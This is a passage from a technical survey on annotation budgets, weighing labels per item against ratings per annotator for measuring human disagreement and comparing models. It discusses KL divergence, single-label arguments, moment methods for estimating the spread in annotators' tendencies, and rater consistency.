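| 50 | 0.137 | 98% | 0.648 | 98% |
| 100 | 0.135 | 100% | 0.652 | 100% |

KL divergence levels off at about ten labels, and entropy correlation levels off somewhere between 20 and 50. According to Kohli, this is because KL divergence depends mostly on the share of the most common label, which a few annotators can estimate fairly well, while entropy also depends on the smaller shares, which take more annotators to measure.

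Training on three labels per item worked surprisingly well, given how poorly three labels describe an item. The entropy of three labels correlates at only 0.44 with the entropy of all 100, but the model trained on three labels per item reached 0.57 on items it had never seen. It presumably did better because it learned from thousands of noisy examples, so errors on similar items partly cancelled out. A team training a model therefore needs fewer labels per item than a team that reports on each item separately.

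A cheaper method is to take the majority label and move a fixed part of its probability to the other labels, which is called label smoothing. Kohli tried five smoothing strengths. The best reduced KL divergence to 0.175, but the entropy correlation never rose above 0.49, because smoothing adds the same uncertainty to every item, however much people disagree about it.

Adding a small constant to each label's count was more useful, because it removes the zeros. With a third of a label added to each of the three counts, ten annotators gave almost the same KL divergence as 100 (0.137 against 0.136). Entropy correlation improved less, to 0.617 against 0.640. Adding a whole label to each count made the results worse with only three annotators, because there were then as many added labels as real ones.

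The gap between the two measures also appeared with a second, larger model and with DICES-990, a set of 990 conversations rated for safety. On DICES-990, three labels per item achieved 90% of the improvement in KL divergence but 62% of the improvement in entropy correlation. The exact thresholds are less certain because Kohli reduced the labels only on the training items and kept all 100 on the 467 items used to decide when to stop training. A team that really had ten labels per item might do a little worse. Kohli also used the same training items throughout, so the experiment doesn't compare collecting 100 labels on each of 2,179 items with spending the same number of labels on about 72,600 items, three for each.

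Other measures have their own thresholds. *Are we chasing ghosts?* (2026) examines estimates of polarisation, which depend on the shape of each item's histogram of ratings. The error in these estimates fell quickly as the first annotators were added but only slightly after about 20 per item, and some error remained however many annotators there were.

A threshold found for one measure may not apply to another. In *Training and Evaluating with Human Label Variation*, Kurniawan, Mistica and colleagues (2025) generated random pairs of human and predicted distributions and scored each pair in several ways. Entropy correlation was almost unrelated to the other scores, with correlations between −0.07 and 0.17. A score based on Jensen–Shannon divergence, a variant of KL divergence that stays finite when a share is zero, had a correlation above 0.9 with the overlap between the two distributions,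 so a K that suits one of these scores probably suits the other.

### Few items with many labels

Gruber, Hechinger and colleagues (2024), in *More Labels or Cases?*, directly compared spending a budget on more labels per item with spending it on more items. They used 1,514 ChaosNLI items with 100 labels each. Unlike Kohli, they aimed to recover each item's true class from the votes, assuming that every item has one and that annotators only partly recognise it.

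Their model has two sets of unknowns: how common each class is, and how people vote on items of that class. For an item with a given set of votes, Bayes' rule then gives

P(class | votes) ∝ P(class) × P(votes | class).

The estimation starts from a guess, uses it to calculate each item's class probabilities, re-estimates the unknowns from those probabilities, and repeats until the values stop changing much. On the full data, items whose true class was "contradiction" received 66% of their votes for contradiction and 31% for "neutral", while truly neutral items received 7% for contradiction. The model therefore classifies an item with 60 neutral votes and 40 contradiction votes as a contradiction. It reassigned about 17% of the items with a neutral majority in this way.

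To see how much data this requires, Gruber and colleagues repeatedly drew smaller datasets and plotted the borders between the classes. Their main plots happen to pair designs of equal cost:

- With 5,000 ratings, 50 items with 100 labels each gave borders that varied noticeably but were close to the right place on average. A thousand items with five labels each gave unstable ones.
- With 25,000 ratings, both 250 items with 100 labels and 1,000 items with 25 labels gave fairly stable borders.

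They conclude that labels per item matter more than the number of items. The model has to learn how votes are typically distributed within each class, and five votes on an item are compatible with several classes. With one label per item, the model could not learn these distributions, because many combinations of classes and voting habits produce the same overall label shares.

The conclusion depends on each item having a true class to recover. That assumption has some basis for these sentence pairs, because whoever wrote the second sentence was asked for one that followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. Toxic comments aren't written to fit an assigned class, so a true class for toxicity would be harder to defend. Gruber and colleagues also judged stability from plots, without calculating an error for each design. Only three of the original five annotators had agreed on each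 item, so collecting many labels may be less useful for clearer items.

### Comparing two models with simulated labels

People often collect annotations to decide which of two models is better. In *Forest vs Tree*, Pandita and colleagues used simulation to find how best to divide a budget for this purpose. The forest in the title is a test with many items, and the tree is a close look at a few.

Each simulated comparison ran as follows:

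1. For every item, the simulator drew a set of true label shares from a Dirichlet distribution, which generates shares that add up to one. The researchers fitted its parameters to real datasets. For the Stanford toxicity data, almost any split between two labels was about equally likely. For D3CODE, one label had an average share of about 68%.
2. It drew K human labels from those shares.
3. It drew K answers for model A from the same shares, which makes A a perfect imitation of the human population.
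4. It drew K answers for model B from a mixture of the true shares and random noise. The results below use 30% noise.
5. It scored both models against the human labels, and repeated the process 1,000 times. A second simulation removed the difference between the models, to show what gaps would arise by chance.

A good design should detect that A is better. The researchers tried budgets from 100 to 50,000 human labels and values of K from 1 to 500. Accuracy was the share of items on which a model's most common answer matched the most common human label. Total variation was the sum of the absolute differences between the model's label shares and the human ones, averaged over items. The table lists the smallest budget that gave a p-value of 0.05 or less, and the best K at that budget. Annotators answered a different question for each of the two sets of job tweets, with five possible labels for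 the first and 12 for the second.

| Data behind the simulation | Accuracy: budget | Accuracy: best K | Total variation: budget | Best K by p-value | Best K by interval width |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford toxicity | 2,500 | 1 | 1,000 | 120 | 5 |
| DICES-350 | 1,000 | 1 | 500 | 80 | 7 |
| D3CODE | 2,500 | 2 | 1,000 | 140 | 7 |
| Job tweets, 5 labels | 250 | 1 | 250 | 40 | 8 |
| Job tweets, 12 labels | 500 | 100 | 250 | 240 | 1 |

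For accuracy, K near 1 was best on four of the five datasets. A larger K makes the most common answer more reliable for both models, and moderate noise in B seldom changes that answer, so B's accuracy gets closer to A's. In simulations of the toxicity data with 2,500 ratings and 20% noise, A had the higher accuracy in 86% of runs at K = 1, 70% at K = 5 and 48% at K = 50.

For total variation, a large K gave the lowest p-values. As explained earlier, even the perfect model appears far from the human shares when there are few labels, which hides the worse model's extra error. A large K removes most of that false distance, but the improvement isn't steady. In the same toxicity simulations, A won 86% of runs at K = 1, 77% at K = 25 and 87% at K = 250.

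The last two columns differ because a p-value depends on the gap between the models relative to its random variation, while the width of a confidence interval depends only on the variation. The job tweets with 12 labels are an extreme case. At K = 1 the interval was 0.020 wide, but the gap was 0.003, far too small to distinguish from zero. At K = 240 the gap was eight times as large. A narrow interval is useful for reporting the size of a gap, but choosing K by width here would have made the gap almost zero.

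Korn and Welty (2026), in *Building better AI benchmarks*, conclude that teams often need more than ten raters per item, and that about 1,000 ratings in total can be enough. That is reasonable for measures of the whole distribution, but it leaves very few items. At K = 140, 1,000 ratings cover seven comments, and at K = 240, 250 ratings cover one. So few items suffice in the simulation because model B is noisy in the same way everywhere. Real models tend to fail on particular kinds of material, such as sarcasm or dialect, and a test with seven comments would probably miss most of them. The researchers didn't explore other kinds of error, and they couldn't afford to test their recommendations on newly collected data.

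In *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024) fitted a similar simulator for numerical ratings to seven datasets and found the lowest p-values at K = 100 in most cases. Detecting a difference between models often required more ratings than the dataset contained. HS-Brexit has 6,720 ratings, but detecting a fairly small difference took 100,000 by mean absolute error, which is the distance between the model's average rating and the human average on each item, averaged over items.

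They also explain why the measure affects the best K. Any change in an item's average rating changes the mean absolute error, so steadier averages help directly. Another measure, "wins", counts the items on which one model is closer to the human average. If the two models' errors on an item are 0.10 and 0.12, a small change in either usually doesn't change the winner. Extra labels on that item then add little, and labeling a new item helps more.

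### The argument for one label per item

A common test compares two classifiers to find which is more accurate. A team can label many items once, or label fewer items several times and take the majority label for each. Dorner and Hardt (2024) prove in *Don't Label Twice* that, with a large enough budget, labeling many items once is more likely to pick the better classifier. Their proof assumes that each item has one of two labels, that the correct label is the one most of the annotator population would choose, and that a random annotator gives it with probability q, which is above one half.

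A short calculation shows why. If the better classifier's true accuracy is higher by ε, its expected lead on a test with single labels is (2q − 1)ε, because wrong labels hide part of the difference. With three labels per item, the majority is right with probability 3q² − 2q³, and the expected lead grows by a factor of

1 + 2q(1 − q),

which is never more than 1.5. Spending the same money on three times as many items reduces the random variation in the lead by a factor of √3, or about 1.73. The extra items are therefore worth more than the cleaner labels.

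For example, suppose two classifiers are 70% and 80% accurate and err independently, annotators are right 80% of the time, and the budget is 300 labels. One label on each of 300 items identifies the better classifier about 95% of the time, compared with about 89% for three labels on each of 100 items.

This calculation only suggests the result, because it compares approximate bounds. The full proof uses Cramér's theorem, which describes how quickly the chance of a misleading average shrinks as a sample grows. The proof applies to large budgets, but Dorner and Hardt also checked nearly five billion combinations of settings, many with small budgets, and found no real exception. The proof still holds when annotators and classifiers make mistakes on the same difficult items. It can fail if labels are less reliable on the items that the better classifier gets right, which might happen if the worse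 classifier had learned the annotators' mistakes. The rule also doesn't apply when new items are expensive, or when the team needs a classifier's exact accuracy, not just the ranking.

This agrees closely with *Forest vs Tree* on accuracy with two labels, but the two define a good model differently. Dorner and Hardt count an answer of "toxic" as correct whether 51% or 99% of people would agree. If two models differ only in how well they predict that percentage, they have the same accuracy, and no number of single labels scored this way can distinguish them. Total variation can, but it requires enough labels on each item to estimate the percentage. Li and colleagues likewise treat the results of Dorner and Hardt and of Kohli as answers to different questions.

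The number of possible labels matters too. Dorner and Hardt leave open the case of more than two labels, but suggest that voting might then extract enough extra information to make several ratings per item worthwhile. The job tweets, which have 12 possible labels, fit that suggestion. A tweet's most common label has an average share of only 27%, so a single annotator usually chooses a different one, while 100 annotators nearly always reveal the most common one. This was the only dataset in *Forest vs Tree* where accuracy did best with a large K.

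Finally, Dorner and Hardt's classifiers give one fixed answer per item, while Pandita and colleagues draw K answers from each model, so a larger K also shows the models' behavior in more detail. Some of the benefit they find may therefore come from sampling the models more often, which costs far less than hiring annotators.

### When the same people rate many items

All of these comparisons treat labels on different items as independent, which would be true if each person rated one item, but annotators usually rate many. A May 2026 follow-up by Pandita and colleagues drops this assumption and replaces the Dirichlet simulator with resampling, which creates new datasets by drawing repeatedly from real ratings. An item or annotator can appear more than once in a new dataset.

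The researchers used three schemes:

- **S1** draws a set of items and a set of annotators, and keeps every rating those annotators gave to those items. A strict annotator is then strict throughout the new dataset. This needs a crossed table, so it works for DICES-350.
- **S2** draws items, and then draws annotators separately for each item from the people who rated it. It ignores whether the same person also rated other items, as the earlier simulations did.
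- **S3** draws whole batches, then items and annotators within each batch. It suits the Stanford toxicity data, with its batches of 20 comments.

As before, model A imitated the human ratings, and model B did the same with some of its answers replaced at random. Comparing S2 with S1 or S3 on the same data shows the effect of tracking the annotators. These are the results with 30% of B's answers replaced.

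| Data and measure | Scheme | Smallest sufficient budget | Best K | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity, accuracy | S2 | 500 | 1 | 0.035 |
| Toxicity, accuracy | S3 | 2,500 | 1 | 0.009 |
| Toxicity, mean absolute error | S2 | 500 | 9 | 0.011 |
| Toxicity, mean absolute error | S3 | 1,000 | 20 | 0.034 |
| DICES-350, accuracy | S2 | 5,000 | 40 | 0.019 |
| DICES-350, accuracy | S1 | 5,000 | 40 | 0.045 |
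| DICES-350, mean absolute error | S2 | 1,000 | 40 | 0.020 |
| DICES-350, mean absolute error | S1 | 1,000 | 100 | 0.032 |

On the toxicity data, the budget for accuracy rises from 500 ratings to 2,500. The researchers tried only a few budgets, including 250, 500, 1,000 and 2,500, so the true increase could be from about twofold to tenfold. On DICES-350, the budget for mean absolute error stays at 1,000 ratings, but the best K rises from 40 to 100. They tried no K larger than 100, so the real optimum may be higher.

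The rise makes sense because the same K people rate every item in a crossed design like S1, so K is also the size of the whole pool. At K = 1, a single person would supply every human label in the test. The team needs more people for the reasons given in the previous section, and under S1 it can add them only by increasing K. If it could give each item a different group of annotators, it could enlarge the pool without increasing K.

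Smaller differences between models made the problem worse. With 20% of B's answers replaced, 25,000 ratings appeared to be enough to detect the difference in accuracy on DICES-350 under S2, but even 50,000 were not enough under S1.

The follow-up also weakens the rule that accuracy needs only one label per item. The rule still held for the toxicity data, but on DICES-350 the best K for accuracy was 40 under both schemes, whereas *Forest vs Tree* had found 1. On D3CODE it was 100 under S2, up from 2. Tracking annotators can't explain these increases, since S2 doesn't track them. The new method uses real items instead of simulated ones and adds noise to model B differently, and either change could be responsible.

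But the toxicity data has only five labels per comment, and a further test suggests that this affects the results. The researchers cut DICES-350 to five annotators, kept all 350 conversations, and repeated the analysis as if this were the original dataset. The p-values then behaved much like those for the toxicity data, and the researchers suggest that the small number of raters may explain the similarity. Resampling only reuses recorded ratings, so drawing 20 for a toxicity comment uses each of the original five about four times. The best K of 20 for mean absolute error therefore doesn't show what 20 different people would have added.

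## Choosing ratings per annotator to measure how people differ

Many labels on one comment show how divided a population is about that comment, but not whether the people who called it toxic also tend to call other comments toxic. Measuring that requires several ratings from each person. The number of ratings per annotator, T, limits how much anyone can learn about the tendency distribution.

### What a second rating adds

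Imagine two populations that each rate comments toxic half the time. In the undecided population, every person has a 50% chance of calling a randomly drawn comment toxic. In the divided population, half the people call every comment toxic and the other half call none toxic.

If each annotator rates one random comment, half of the answers are yes in both populations, and even a million annotators couldn't tell them apart. If each annotator rates two different random comments, the populations look nothing alike:

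| Population | Yes to both | One yes, one no | No to both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undecided | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| Divided | 50% | 0% | 50% |

Ten undecided people would each repeat their own first rating only about once in 1,000 tries, so ten annotators with two ratings each are more informative here than a million with one.

The yes-yes pairs also give the variance of the tendencies. A person with tendency p says yes twice with probability p², if the two answers are independent. Across the population, the share of yes-yes pairs is therefore the average of p². A variance is the average of the squares minus the square of the average, so

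Var(p) = P(yes, yes) − mean².

This gives 0.25 − 0.25 = 0 for the undecided population and 0.50 − 0.25 = 0.25 for the divided one. In these extreme cases, the mean and variance determine the whole distribution. A variance of zero means everyone has the same tendency. With a mean of one half, the variance can be 0.25 only if everyone is at 0 or 1.

In *Learning Populations of Parameters*, Tian, Kong and Valiant (2017) used the same reasoning to ask whether some dog litters have a higher chance of male puppies than others. Each litter corresponds to an annotator, and each puppy to a rating. In Norwegian Kennel Club records of litters with ten or more puppies, the average chance of a male was about 0.497, and the average of the squared chance was about 0.249. If every litter had the same chance, the average of the squared chance would be 0.247. The difference of about 0.002 is the estimated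 variance. They conclude that the data can't distinguish the distribution from one in which every litter has a one-half chance of producing males.

### Measuring the spread with a fixed number of ratings

Two ratings per person are the minimum for estimating the variance but rarely the best choice. An annotator who rates T comments supplies T(T − 1)/2 pairs of ratings, so ten ratings give 45 pairs, while two give only one. But for the same total number of ratings, a larger T means fewer annotators.

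The table shows the approximate standard error of the estimated variance for 1,000 ratings, when each annotator receives a separate random set of comments. In the widely spread population, tendencies are spread evenly from 0 to 1, with a true variance of 0.083. In the clustered population, they form a bell shape around one half, with a true variance of 0.025, a tenth of the labels' total variance.

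| Ratings per annotator (T) | Annotators (R) | Error, widely spread | Error, clustered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 500 | 0.011 | 0.011 |
| 5 | 200 | 0.009 | 0.007 |
| 10 | 100 | 0.010 | 0.006 |
| 20 | 50 | 0.012 | 0.007 |
| 50 | 20 | 0.018 | 0.008 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.024 | 0.011 |

The best number of ratings per annotator, T, is about five for the widely spread population and about ten for the clustered one. People in the clustered population differ only a little, so each must give more ratings before those differences can be distinguished from chance. In the widely spread population, a few ratings are enough to show each person's leaning, and the main risk is recruiting an unusual set of people.

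### Two populations that three ratings can't separate

The variance measures how far people differ but not in what way. Suppose that in a two-group population, half the people have a tendency of 20% and half have a tendency of 80%. In a three-group population, 18% of people never say yes, 64% say yes half the time, and 18% always say yes. Both populations have a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 0.09, and they also give identical results when each annotator supplies three ratings:

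| Ratings each | Population | 0 yes | 1 yes | 2 yes | 3 yes | 4 yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Two groups | 26% | 24% | 24% | 26% | – |
| 3 | Three groups | 26% | 24% | 24% | 26% | – |
| 4 | Two groups | 20.56% | 21.76% | 15.36% | 21.76% | 20.56% |
| 4 | Three groups | 22% | 16% | 24% | 16% | 22% |

With three ratings per person, a team couldn't tell whether 18% of the population calls everything toxic or nobody does. A fourth rating distinguishes the two populations. The share of people who answer yes all four times is similar, at 20.56% and 22%, but the share who answer yes twice and no twice differs by almost nine points. Using only the count of those even splits, a team with about 225 annotators would pick the right population 95% of the time.

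### Why T ratings reveal T moments

The k-th moment of the tendency distribution is the average of pᵏ across the population. The first moment is the mean, and the first two together give the variance. The two-group and three-group populations share their first three moments (0.5, 0.34 and 0.26), but their fourth moments are 0.2056 and 0.22.

A person who rates T random comments says yes to exactly k of them with probability

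C(T, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ᵀ⁻ᵏ,

where C(T, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from T. Multiplied out, this contains no power of p higher than pᵀ. For two yeses in three ratings, for example, it is 3p² − 3p³. Averaging over the population turns each power into a moment, so the share of people with two yeses is 3 × (0.34 − 0.26), or 24%. Any two populations with the same first T moments therefore produce the same results, and recruiting more people can't separate them.

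Psychologists found this limit in the 1960s. Lord studied how ability is distributed among test takers in *Estimating True-Score Distributions in Psychological Testing (an Empirical Bayes Estimation Problem)* (1967), which became a journal article in 1969. A person's "true score" was their underlying chance of answering correctly, which corresponds to an annotator's tendency. Lord showed that a test with n questions determines only the first n moments of the true scores, "even given an infinite number of observations".

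### Recovering the distribution from its moments

Although T ratings can't usually determine the whole distribution, they can narrow it down a good deal. Tian and colleagues begin by estimating each moment. If an annotator says yes X times in T ratings, the estimate of the k-th moment is the average over annotators of

C(X, k)/C(T, k).

This is the share of all sets of k ratings in which every answer was yes. Someone with three yeses in four ratings has six pairs, three of them yes-yes, so they contribute 0.5 to the second moment. Squaring the observed rate of 0.75 would give 0.5625, which is too high on average because it also pairs each rating with itself.

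The next step is to find a distribution with those moments. Tian and colleagues divide the range from 0 to 1 into a fine grid of tendencies, 0, 1/m, 2/m and so on, and let qᵢ be the share of people at the point i/m. A standard optimisation method called linear programming then finds the shares that minimise

Σₖ wₖ × |Σᵢ qᵢ(i/m)ᵏ − estimated k-th moment|,

where k runs from 1 to T, no share is negative, and the shares add up to one. The weights wₖ give more influence to the moments that the data measure more precisely. (Another version squares the differences.) The search always returns some distribution, but others may fit just as well. With three ratings each and perfect moment estimates, the two-group population, the three-group population and any blend of them would fit perfectly.

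### How large the error can be

Tian and colleagues measure the error by the earth mover's distance, also called the Wasserstein distance. This is the least movement needed to turn one distribution into the other, counted as the share of people moved times how far they move. For example, moving 10% of people by 20 points contributes 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 to the distance.

The two-group and three-group populations are 0.264 apart. With three ratings per person, the data can't distinguish them, so any estimate is at least 0.132 from one of them. Tian and colleagues prove more generally that, for any number of ratings per person T, there are two distributions with the same first T moments that are more than 1/(2T) apart. Every method therefore has an expected error above 1/(4T) on some population, however many annotators are in the pool.

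They also prove an upper limit for their own method. With probability at least 1 − δ, the distance between its estimate and the true tendencies of the people in the pool is at most

π/T + 3ᵀ × T × √(3 ln(2T/δ)/R).

The first term comes from the error in approximating a function with a polynomial. The earth mover's distance between two distributions is the largest difference between a function's averages under the two, taken over all functions whose slope never exceeds one. For any such function, some polynomial of degree T approximates it to within π/(2T). If two distributions have the same first T moments, the polynomial has the same average under both, so the original function's averages can differ by at most twice π/(2T), or π/T.

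The second term covers sampling error in the moments. It shrinks as the number of annotators grows, but the factor 3ᵀ makes it very large unless T is very small. To bring it down to 0.1 with 95% confidence, the formula requires about 430,000 annotators at T = 2 and more than two billion at T = 5. Real studies need far fewer because the bound is conservative. In a test on 25,156 airline flights, the method used six or ten records per flight to estimate how the chance of a late departure varied between flights. The estimate closely matched the distribution calculated from each flight's full set of at least 50 records.

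An alternative is to treat each annotator's observed rate as their tendency. The error then shrinks only as 1/√T, however many people take part, because each rate has its own sampling error. The last column below shows this error for a population in which everyone's true tendency is 50%.

| Ratings per annotator (T) | Lower limit for any method, 1/(4T) | Moment method's upper limit, unlimited pool | Error from using observed rates |
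|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.05 | 0.63 | 0.19 |
| 10 | 0.025 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| 20 | 0.013 | 0.16 | 0.09 |
| 100 | 0.003 | 0.03 | 0.04 |

With ten ratings each, the observed rates of these identical people would be off from their true tendency by 12 points on average. Plotting raw rates from short records therefore tends to show more variety among annotators than there is. The moment method's upper limit on error is higher than the raw rates' error until T is fairly large, because the limit has to hold for every possible population. When everyone is at 50%, the first two moments are enough to show that nobody differs, so with a large pool the method's error would be far below its limit.

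A distribution recovered in this way can also serve as the starting point for estimating one person's tendency, which a later section covers.

### Maximum likelihood for longer records

High moments are hard to estimate because they depend on long runs of yeses, which are often rare. In *Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Learning Populations of Parameters*, Vinayak, Kong and colleagues (2019) count how many annotators gave no yeses, one yes, two yeses and so on, then choose the tendency distribution that makes those counts most probable. This avoids estimating each moment separately. It is the same as minimising the KL divergence between the observed shares of annotators with each number of yeses and the shares the distribution predicts.

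They prove that the error is of order 1/T when T is at most a multiple of log R. For larger T, it is of order 1/√(T log R), which still improves on the 1/√T from using observed rates. No method can do better in either range, apart from constant factors. The moment method achieves the same order of error for small T but fails for larger T, where its highest moments are too noisy.

The result for larger T holds only for T up to roughly R^(2/9). Ignoring constants, that limit is about 22 ratings each for a million annotators but fewer than five each for a thousand, so the result may not apply to ordinary annotation projects. Vinayak and colleagues believe the true limit is nearer R^(2/3), or about 100 ratings each for a thousand annotators.

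Maximum likelihood doesn't remove the ambiguity that comes from a small T. Many distributions can predict the same best-fitting shares, and a program will return just one of them, so a sharp peak in its output may be missing from other distributions that fit equally well.

### Assuming a few types of people

Extra assumptions can reduce the number of ratings needed. One is that the population consists of K types, with everyone in a type sharing the same tendency. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) cites a 1960s result that yes-or-no data identify the K tendencies and the size of each type if and only if each person gives at least 2K − 1 ratings. Two types need three ratings per person, and three types need five.

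Two ratings per person are not enough to identify two types of annotator, because they provide only two moments and there are three unknowns, the two tendencies and the share of people in one type. For example, the moments 0.5 and 0.34 fit a population split equally between tendencies of 20% and 80%, but they also fit one in which 64% of people have a tendency of 27.5% and the rest 90%. *Mixtures of Experts Models* (2018) points out that this ambiguity remains however large the sample grows and also affects Bayesian methods. A third rating resolves it, because three yeses occur in 26% of cases in the first population and 27.6% in the second.

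The three-group population from earlier also fits those three-rating results, but the analysis excludes it by assuming two types of annotator. If that assumption is wrong, the analysis will still return two groups, with precise but misleading estimates. Collecting a fourth rating from each annotator can test the assumption. The equal split between two types predicts that 15% of annotators will give two ratings of each kind, so an observed share of 24% would count against it.

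Labels with more options can separate more types. *Identifying Behavioral Types* (Kops, Manzini and colleagues, 2026) studies people who choose from a set of alternatives on several occasions. It assumes that everyone faces the same questions, each person's type stays fixed, and choices are independent given a person's type. Three occasions can then be enough to recover how common each type is and how it chooses, but two are not. For r types, the paper's guarantee requires at least 2r + 2 answer options across the three questions. Three yes-or-no questions have six options in total, enough for two types. If any type might choose any answer, three questions with five options each can separate up to six types, except when the probabilities coincide in special ways.

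### Assuming a smooth distribution

Lord preferred to assume that the distribution of ability is a smooth curve, without isolated spikes. Two smooth curves with the same first n moments also have the same best-fitting polynomial of degree n. If both lie close to that polynomial, they must lie close to each other. Lord had tests of at least 15 questions in mind. The argument is much weaker for three or four ratings, because a polynomial of degree three or four fits many smooth curves badly.

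Estimating a smooth curve of how people differ also requires a large pool of people. When Lord fitted the scores of 3,135 people on a 15-question test exactly, the estimated curve swung wildly and included negative numbers of people. Restricting the curve helped, but eight simulated samples from the same population, each with 1,000 people and 24 questions, still gave substantially different curves. Lord recommended more than 10,000 people. Even with 20,000 pupils, a plain bell shape and a curve with an extra bump could both fit the scores on one test. But the two curves predicted similar test scores, so the choice between them mattered little for some practical uses.

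Lee and Kennedy (2026), in *Minimax Rates for Learning Smooth Populations of Parameters*, describe how the limits on estimating a smooth distribution change with T, the number of ratings per person. When T is small, some uncertainty remains however many people take part. At intermediate values, adding people reduces the sampling error, but T still limits how much detail anyone can recover. Once T is large enough, the error shrinks with the number of people at the usual rate for estimating a smooth curve.

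They also allow for unequal workloads, which are common in annotation. Only someone with at least k ratings can contribute to the k-th moment, so a high average T doesn't guarantee good estimates of the high moments. In MD-Agreement, a few workers did much of the labelling, so they would supply nearly all the information about fine detail. If they are stricter or more lenient than occasional workers, the low and high moments will describe different groups of people.

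### Why the items must vary

The formulas so far assume that every annotator receives a separate random sample of items. Suppose instead that everyone rates the same two comments, one clearly toxic and one harmless, and all agree on both. Half the answers are yes, but no annotator answers yes to both comments, so the estimated variance is 0 − 0.25 = −0.25, which is impossible because a variance can't be negative.

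When annotators rate the same two comments, one should subtract the product of the comments' yes shares instead of the squared mean. Here that product is 1 × 0 = 0, which gives the correct variance of zero. Averaging the result of the subtraction over many pairs of comments estimates how much people differ across that collection.

The same issue affects Tian and colleagues' estimates of the political leanings of 3,116 US counties from eight presidential elections. They treat the eight results as independent draws from each county's leaning. But every county took part in the same elections, and a national landslide shifts the results in many counties at once.

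Annotators who receive different items can also look different merely because some had harder ones. Luby, Mazumder and Junker (2019), in *Psychometric Analysis of Forensic Examiner Behavior*, analyse decisions by 169 fingerprint examiners, who each compared about 100 pairs of prints from a set of 744. They use the Rasch model, in which the chance of a correct answer is

1/(1 + e^−(skill − difficulty)).

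The model estimates each examiner's skill and each pair's difficulty together. Examiners with raw scores between 94% and 96% correct had noticeably different skill estimates, partly because some had seen harder pairs. Random assignment reduces these differences in difficulty on average, but they can still be large for individual annotators when T is small.

### Repeating the same item

A person's ratings of different, randomly chosen items show whether they have a lasting tendency, such as strictness. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) reports a case study in which annotators judged one another's labels and some were persistently stricter than others. But ratings of different items can't show how consistently a person would judge the same item twice.

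Suppose Ida calls half of all comments toxic and always gives the same answer to the same comment, while Jon tosses a coin every time. If they rate random comments once each, both say yes half the time, with no pattern to tell them apart. Repeating comments reveals the difference, because Ida will always give the same answer again and Jon will do so only half the time.

Repeats can't replace different items either. If everyone agrees on which half of the comments are toxic and answers consistently, half of the repeated pairs will be yes-yes. Putting that share into the variance formula gives 0.25, the same as for the divided population, but here all of the variance comes from differences between comments rather than between people.

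In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) measured consistency by repeatedly asking people which of two fictional patients should receive a kidney. Participants answered 60 questions in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six questions appeared in every session, and in the larger of the two studies they appeared twice per session. The researchers shuffled the patients' positions and the order of the details to make the repeats harder to notice. Of the 82 people recruited for the larger study, 52 gave at least 300 answers and stayed in the analysis.

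Stability was the share of times a person chose their own more frequent answer to a repeated question. It was at least 99% for the three questions on which nearly everyone agreed, and between 86% and 88% for the three controversial ones. Only five of the 52 people always gave the same answer to each of the six questions.

We can use these figures to compare how much people differ from each other with how inconsistent each person is. On one controversial question, 63% of all answers favoured the same patient, so two answers from different people would differ about 47% of the time. The average stability and its spread across participants imply that two answers from the same person differed about 20% of the time. Half the gap between these two rates is the variance between people, about 0.13, compared with a total variance of 0.23. Lasting differences between people therefore account for a little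 over half of the variation on this question, at least over two weeks.

Carelessness doesn't seem to explain the changes. On the controversial questions, people took longer over answers that departed from their usual choice. They also answered less consistently when a model of their other choices scored the two patients as nearly equal. People are therefore least consistent on close calls, which are also the items that reveal most about where a person's choice switches from one patient to the other.

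Boerstler and colleagues also trained a separate model on each session. In the larger study, models from the same person's sessions agreed on about 80% of possible questions, while models of different people agreed on 73%. The comparison is uneven, which may help explain the small gap. Each same-person model learned from one session, while each model used to compare different people learned from all of a person's sessions and so contained less noise. Even for an imaginary person who followed one fixed rule, models from different sessions agreed only 89% of the time.

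Experts are inconsistent too. Luby and colleagues cite a retest in which fingerprint examiners judged 25 of the same pairs again after seven months. The examiners repeated 90% of their decisions on prints from the same source and 85.9% on prints from different sources.

How consistent a person appears also depends on what the task records. In Shvets (2026), *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not*, one expert divided three Sumerian myths into segments and gave each segment one of seven labels. Months later, the expert placed the boundaries in much the same places but labelled the segments differently. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated the similarity of two answers on a five-point scale, then re-rated some pairs after a long delay with the order reversed. All the repeat ratings were within one point of the originals. That is close agreement on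 the scale, but a one-point change could still reverse a yes-or-no label based on a cutoff.

### Memory and real change

Researchers usually measure consistency by giving annotators some of the same items again after a delay. *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (2020) notes that this takes extra time and money. The method assumes that people judge the repeated items afresh, but someone who remembers their first answer may repeat it. Rettig and Struminskaya (2023), who studied recall of survey answers after four months, warn that this can make answers look more reliable than they are.

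If annotators rating an item a second time copy a share m of their answers from memory, and fresh judgements would differ from the first at rate d, the observed rate of change is (1 − m)d. With a true rate of 25% and 40% of answers copied, only 15% would change. The data would then understate each person's inconsistency and overstate the lasting differences between people. Hiding the repeated items among many others, as Boerstler and colleagues did, should reduce copying but can't rule it out.

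A longer delay gives people time to forget, but also time to change their minds or learn from the work. *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026) studies that change by having annotators label the same texts before and after the main task. Such drift also makes estimates from different items unreliable, because a person's T ratings no longer come from one fixed tendency. If everyone's rate of yes answers rose from 20% to 80% during a project, a pair with one early and one late rating would be yes-yes only 16% of the time, and the variance formula would give 0.16 − 0.25 = −0.09. Comparing each rating with the average for its stage of the project removes a shift that everyone shares, but not changes that differ from person to person. A team that expects those needs several ratings from each person at each stage.

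## Learning population preferences from people who compare only once or twice

Measuring how people differ takes several ratings from each person, and some of the largest collections of human judgements have fewer than that. On Chatbot Arena, a public website, visitors type a request, see answers from two unnamed AI models and pick the one they prefer. The site combines these votes into one ranking. An early dataset from the site has 240,000 votes from 90,000 people, an average of fewer than three each (Aiyer and Shao, 2026, *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*). Even with unlimited visitors, votes like these can fail to rank first the model that people value most on average.

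### The Bradley–Terry model

To get from choices to values, researchers usually use the Bradley–Terry model. It gives the chance that a person prefers A to B as

1/(1 + e^−β(a − b)),

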